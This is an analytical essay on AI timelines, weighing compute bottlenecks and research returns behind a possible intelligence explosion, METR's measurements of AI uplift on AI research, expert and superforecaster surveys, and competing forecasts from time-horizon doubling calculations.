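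Whether labour can replace computing power depends on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, researchers can make up for having fewer processors by choosing experiments more carefully. If methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers have to test them near full size, and additional ideas have to wait for computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. Its baseline model finds that the two are strong substitutes, but a model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments finds that they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero. The data on spending and wages are too thin to settle which is right.

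### Whether the gains shrink

Research becomes harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of processors. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the last, even though the problems get harder.

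Each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before if r = 1.2, 28% less if r = 1.9, and 19% more if r = 0.8. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates favour the premise.

However, this calculation leaves out computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed computing power produces only 1.46 times as much research effort. Progress then speeds up only if 0.55 × r is above 1, which means r above about 1.8. Only the top of Ho and Whitfill's range would exceed that, if their estimates apply to effort measured this way.

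AI companies can also add processors. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the same formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year even with no extra labour. Progress could therefore keep accelerating as long as companies can pay for more processors, although better software alone would not sustain it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the productivity gains so far have been too small for a self-sustaining explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the level needed.

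### From AI research to other work

AI systems could get better at AI research without getting better at other work. For example, learning to optimise training code would not by itself teach a system how to negotiate. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how performance on them relates to wider ability.

An automated AI researcher could improve AI's ability to do other work without being good at that work itself. If it discovers a training method that needs a tenth as many examples, developers can use it to train models for law or medicine. It could also write practice tasks for those fields and build the software to grade them. This makes it fairly plausible that automating AI research would lead to AI that can do other jobs done at a computer, even if AI has many separate abilities that developers must improve one by one.

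It is less plausible when the training examples have to come from the physical world. Better algorithms do not shorten clinical trials, and robots need either practice with real objects or simulations good enough to replace that practice. AI might therefore surpass people at most office work while remaining poor at nursing or plumbing. It could then meet Karnofsky's condition about doing the work of scientists years before it meets his condition about ordinary jobs.

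### Whether a bottleneck has appeared

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, may be less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The speed-up also surprised well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Those who predicted that waiting for experiments or a lack of judgement would hold AI back have so far underestimated the pace.

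Others emphasize what people still do. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Kirgis and colleagues' agents could not tell when a problem was adequately solved. The pace of AI research could double even if people still chose nearly all the problems and judged nearly all the results, as long as agents did enough of the work in between.

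The readings differ mainly about the next few doublings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps separate them by modelling two effects of better technology. The same processors can do more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If that share stops shrinking, cheaper AI labour eventually adds little. For example, if choosing problems and judging results take a fifth of researchers' time and AI cannot speed them up, researchers can become at most five times as productive. Cotra's tenfold gain would then be impossible, and part of the acceleration would have to come from something else, such as more computing power.

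Researchers could measure the human share by timing the same people on different kinds of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast. Judgement is harder to measure than a script's running time, but METR could test it by asking other participants which research proposals to fund, then checking their choices against results that a company already has but the participants have not seen. If newer models kept making people faster at improving scripts but did not help them choose proposals, judgement would be the bottleneck.

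A company could test whether it is short of computing power by doubling the amount available for experiments in some randomly chosen teams and giving other teams early access to a better model. If the teams with more computing power made much more progress than those with the better model, AI systems would be producing ideas faster than the company could test them. The company could measure progress by how much computation each team's discoveries saved in training the next model.

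Companies could also record who proposed each improvement in a finished model, who decided to pursue it and who judged that it worked, then weight each improvement by the computation it saved. They could publish the shares attributed to people and to AI without revealing the improvements themselves. If AI's share of the proposals and decisions rose from one model to the next, people would be becoming less of a limit on progress. If it stayed near zero while agents wrote almost all the code, faster progress would still depend on the judgement of a small number of people.

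## Published forecasts and the assumptions that separate them

Published forecasts date the arrival of advanced AI anywhere from 2027 to the next century. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the evidence, but a lot of it comes from how the question is posed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean by "AI timelines", from the development of a system with particular abilities to the death of everyone. Even two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce dates about 70 years apart.

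### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Another asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour. For both questions, respondents were instructed to consider what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

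| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These are the years in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 10% or 50%.

The survey's forecast for full automation is 69 years later than its forecast for high-level machine intelligence. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, full automation should come no later, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same pattern in a 2016 survey, whose 352 respondents forecast machines that could do every task in about 45 years and full automation in 122 years.

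Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents less ready to believe that machines would soon do everything. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

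The forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight to produce the headline date of 2047.

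Respondents also misjudged the order in which some abilities would arrive. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house by about 2040 and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042. They gave even odds that it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that year, reviewers rejected both papers.

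### Newer surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

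The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it multiplies the medians of separate answers. Respondents also had to guess what other panelists would think. After critics objected to similar wording in an earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report.

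LEAP's experts also gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have affected society at least as much as agriculture did, which is about what Karnofsky meant by transformative. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians. Still, they suggest that many experts think AI could transform society before any system meets the panel's strict standard for AGI, a possibility that the task-automation view allows.

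Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 respondents to the AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for the same milestone. The AI Digest recruited mostly through social media and its own newsletter, so people who already expected rapid progress were probably more likely to take part.

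METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to find out where they disagree. It asked how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027 and, separately, how likely such an acceleration was to transform society. Two people who forecast the same date for transformative AI may answer these questions very differently, which their dates alone would not show.

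### Four current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its dates on November 10, 2026, in the post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its earlier *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a purely economic method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, summarises predictions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Tadepalli (2026) takes a sceptical view in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*.

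| Forecast | Milestone | Trend it extends | Decisive assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces human AI researchers | Pace of AI research at Anthropic | AI caused most of the recent speed-up | 2027 |
| Revenue method | $100 trillion a year in AI revenue | Revenue growing 4.1-fold a year | That growth continues for six years | End of 2031 |
| Metaculus | A system that meets set test criteria | Forecasters' own judgement | Meeting the criteria shows general intelligence | About 2030 |
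| Tadepalli | AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work | None | Fields outside AI research hold progress back | Probably after 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues take the task-automation view but focus on one kind of work, AI research. Their milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect the automated researchers to reach the general-intelligence milestone soon afterward, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. All their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

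METR's report on Anthropic influenced this forecast most. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. At the low end of METR's range, total progress would be only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. Several simple extrapolations by the group gave dates in 2027 or 2028, but these agree partly because they share evidence about Anthropic. The group published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz, who takes the report seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

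Tadepalli objects that METR measured only AI research, so its report is no evidence that automated researchers would soon master other work. People who forecast later dates often expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back, and he argues that METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. This is his best argument, although AI researchers might find training methods that need much less data. He does not say when he expects superintelligence.

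He also doubts the size of the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. His calculations imply that making researchers *k* times as fast is worth about as much as having *k*² times as many. If AI made them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers would give up only 40% of their colleagues to keep the best agents instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies that they work about 1.3 times as fast (√(1/0.6)) as they would with GPT-5.2. The 1.3 leaves out whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided.

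The revenue method follows the broad route of the task-automation view. AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025. If that grew 4.1-fold each year, after six years they would be earning about $100 trillion a year, roughly the world's annual output. The date depends heavily on the growth rate. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) shows that if Anthropic's growth in early 2026 continued, the company's revenue would pass current world output in early 2028. Wiblin does not expect this to happen, and such short-term trends rarely last.

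The revenue threshold is also much too high for most definitions of transformative AI. Suppose AI did half the world's paid work, measured by wages, for a tenth of what people now earn for it. Wages total about $50 trillion a year, so AI would bring in $2.5 trillion a year. Revenue would reach that level in the spring of 2029 if the 4.1-fold trend continued. The AI Futures Project gives the method only some weight, because revenue trends change often and nobody knows what revenue would indicate AGI.

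Metaculus forecasters mostly follow the general-intelligence view, because they predict when a system will meet a list of criteria, whether or not the economy has changed by then. Their forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even for questions that require robotics. The RAND review appeared in early 2026, so its figures do not reflect METR's report.

### How earlier forecasts have done

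A forecast based on benchmarks can be wrong about future scores or about what those scores imply. The AI Digest's survey tested how well people could predict scores by asking them at the start of 2025 to forecast results for the end of the year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 81% |
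| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly right about two of the five benchmarks and slightly too optimistic about another, but revenue was almost double what they expected. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy about scores did not show whose date was more believable. Epoch AI points out that the forecaster Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it.

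*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast in this field, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. The group later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they wrote it, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think AGI most likely to arrive in 2027 and still give it less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

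In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% the scenario had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizon at 80% reliability kept pace with one version of their model but ran at only 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

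They also thought that AI was speeding up AI research much less than they had predicted. AI had become better at programming, but they had overestimated how much this would help researchers. By November, METR's report suggested the opposite. Lifland and colleagues interpreted it as showing that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can look too fast in February and too slow in November, especially when the most important quantity is so hard to measure.

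Cotra's forecast for 2026 was mainly about benchmark scores. The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast in January was 24 hours, which she set higher to allow for a possible speed-up. In March, she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Models had reached roughly 40 hours by November, which matches her 80th percentile from January and is well below her March guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Cotra had come third out of 421 in the AI Digest's survey, so these scores were hard to predict even for a skilled forecaster.

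LEAP's panelists were too cautious about the same measure. Their median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. Before their survey closed, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030, but the newest models are already at about 7.4 hours if their curve is shaped like GPT-5's.

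Ryan Greenblatt first overestimated and then underestimated how quickly models would improve. At the start of 2025 he thought models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by about August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He then expected horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. At that rate, models would have reached a one-week horizon in mid-2027, but they reached it by November 2026.

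Even if Greenblatt had forecast time horizons correctly, they alone would not have given him a date for automated research. He thought it would take about two years to get from 80% success on month-long tasks to automating research engineering, and another three to eighteen months to automate the rest of AI research. He based these estimates largely on judgement, and they cannot be tested using results on METR's tasks.

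### One trend with different thresholds

To get a date from METR's graph, a forecaster needs a threshold and a doubling time. If the horizon is now *h* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a threshold *T* after

d × log₂(T/h) months.

In November 2026, the time horizon *h* was about 40 hours at 50% reliability. The table compares METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months with the older one of seven months, and a threshold of one working month with a threshold of one working year.

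| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | March 2030 |

The four dates span almost three years, although they all start from the same measurement. Raising the threshold from a month to a year adds 13 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one, so the choice of threshold matters more if progress is slower. Requiring 80% reliability reduces the current horizon from 40 hours to about 7.4. This adds nearly nine months to each date in the faster column and 17 months to each in the slower one, moving the last date to the summer of 2031.

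Forecasters do not agree on how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can take over human work. Cotra argues that people can usually divide a month's work into smaller pieces, and can almost always divide a year's. If AI could do this well, systems that reliably completed two-week tasks might manage projects of any size, with some systems planning and others carrying out the pieces. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the 80% horizon required for AI to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. At the update's doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by six or seven months.

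The doubling time is equally debatable. According to *METR Time Horizons*, either the fast pace is temporary, benchmarks can saturate without AGI, or AGI is on track to arrive in the late 2020s.

Naam would also reject the starting point, because he thinks companies' own data are a better guide than METR's tests. OpenAI's success rates imply a horizon of 2.4 hours in October 2026. If that doubles every five months, AI reaches a one-month horizon in the spring of 2029 and a one-year horizon in late 2030. METR's tests and latest doubling time put the one-month horizon nearly two years earlier.
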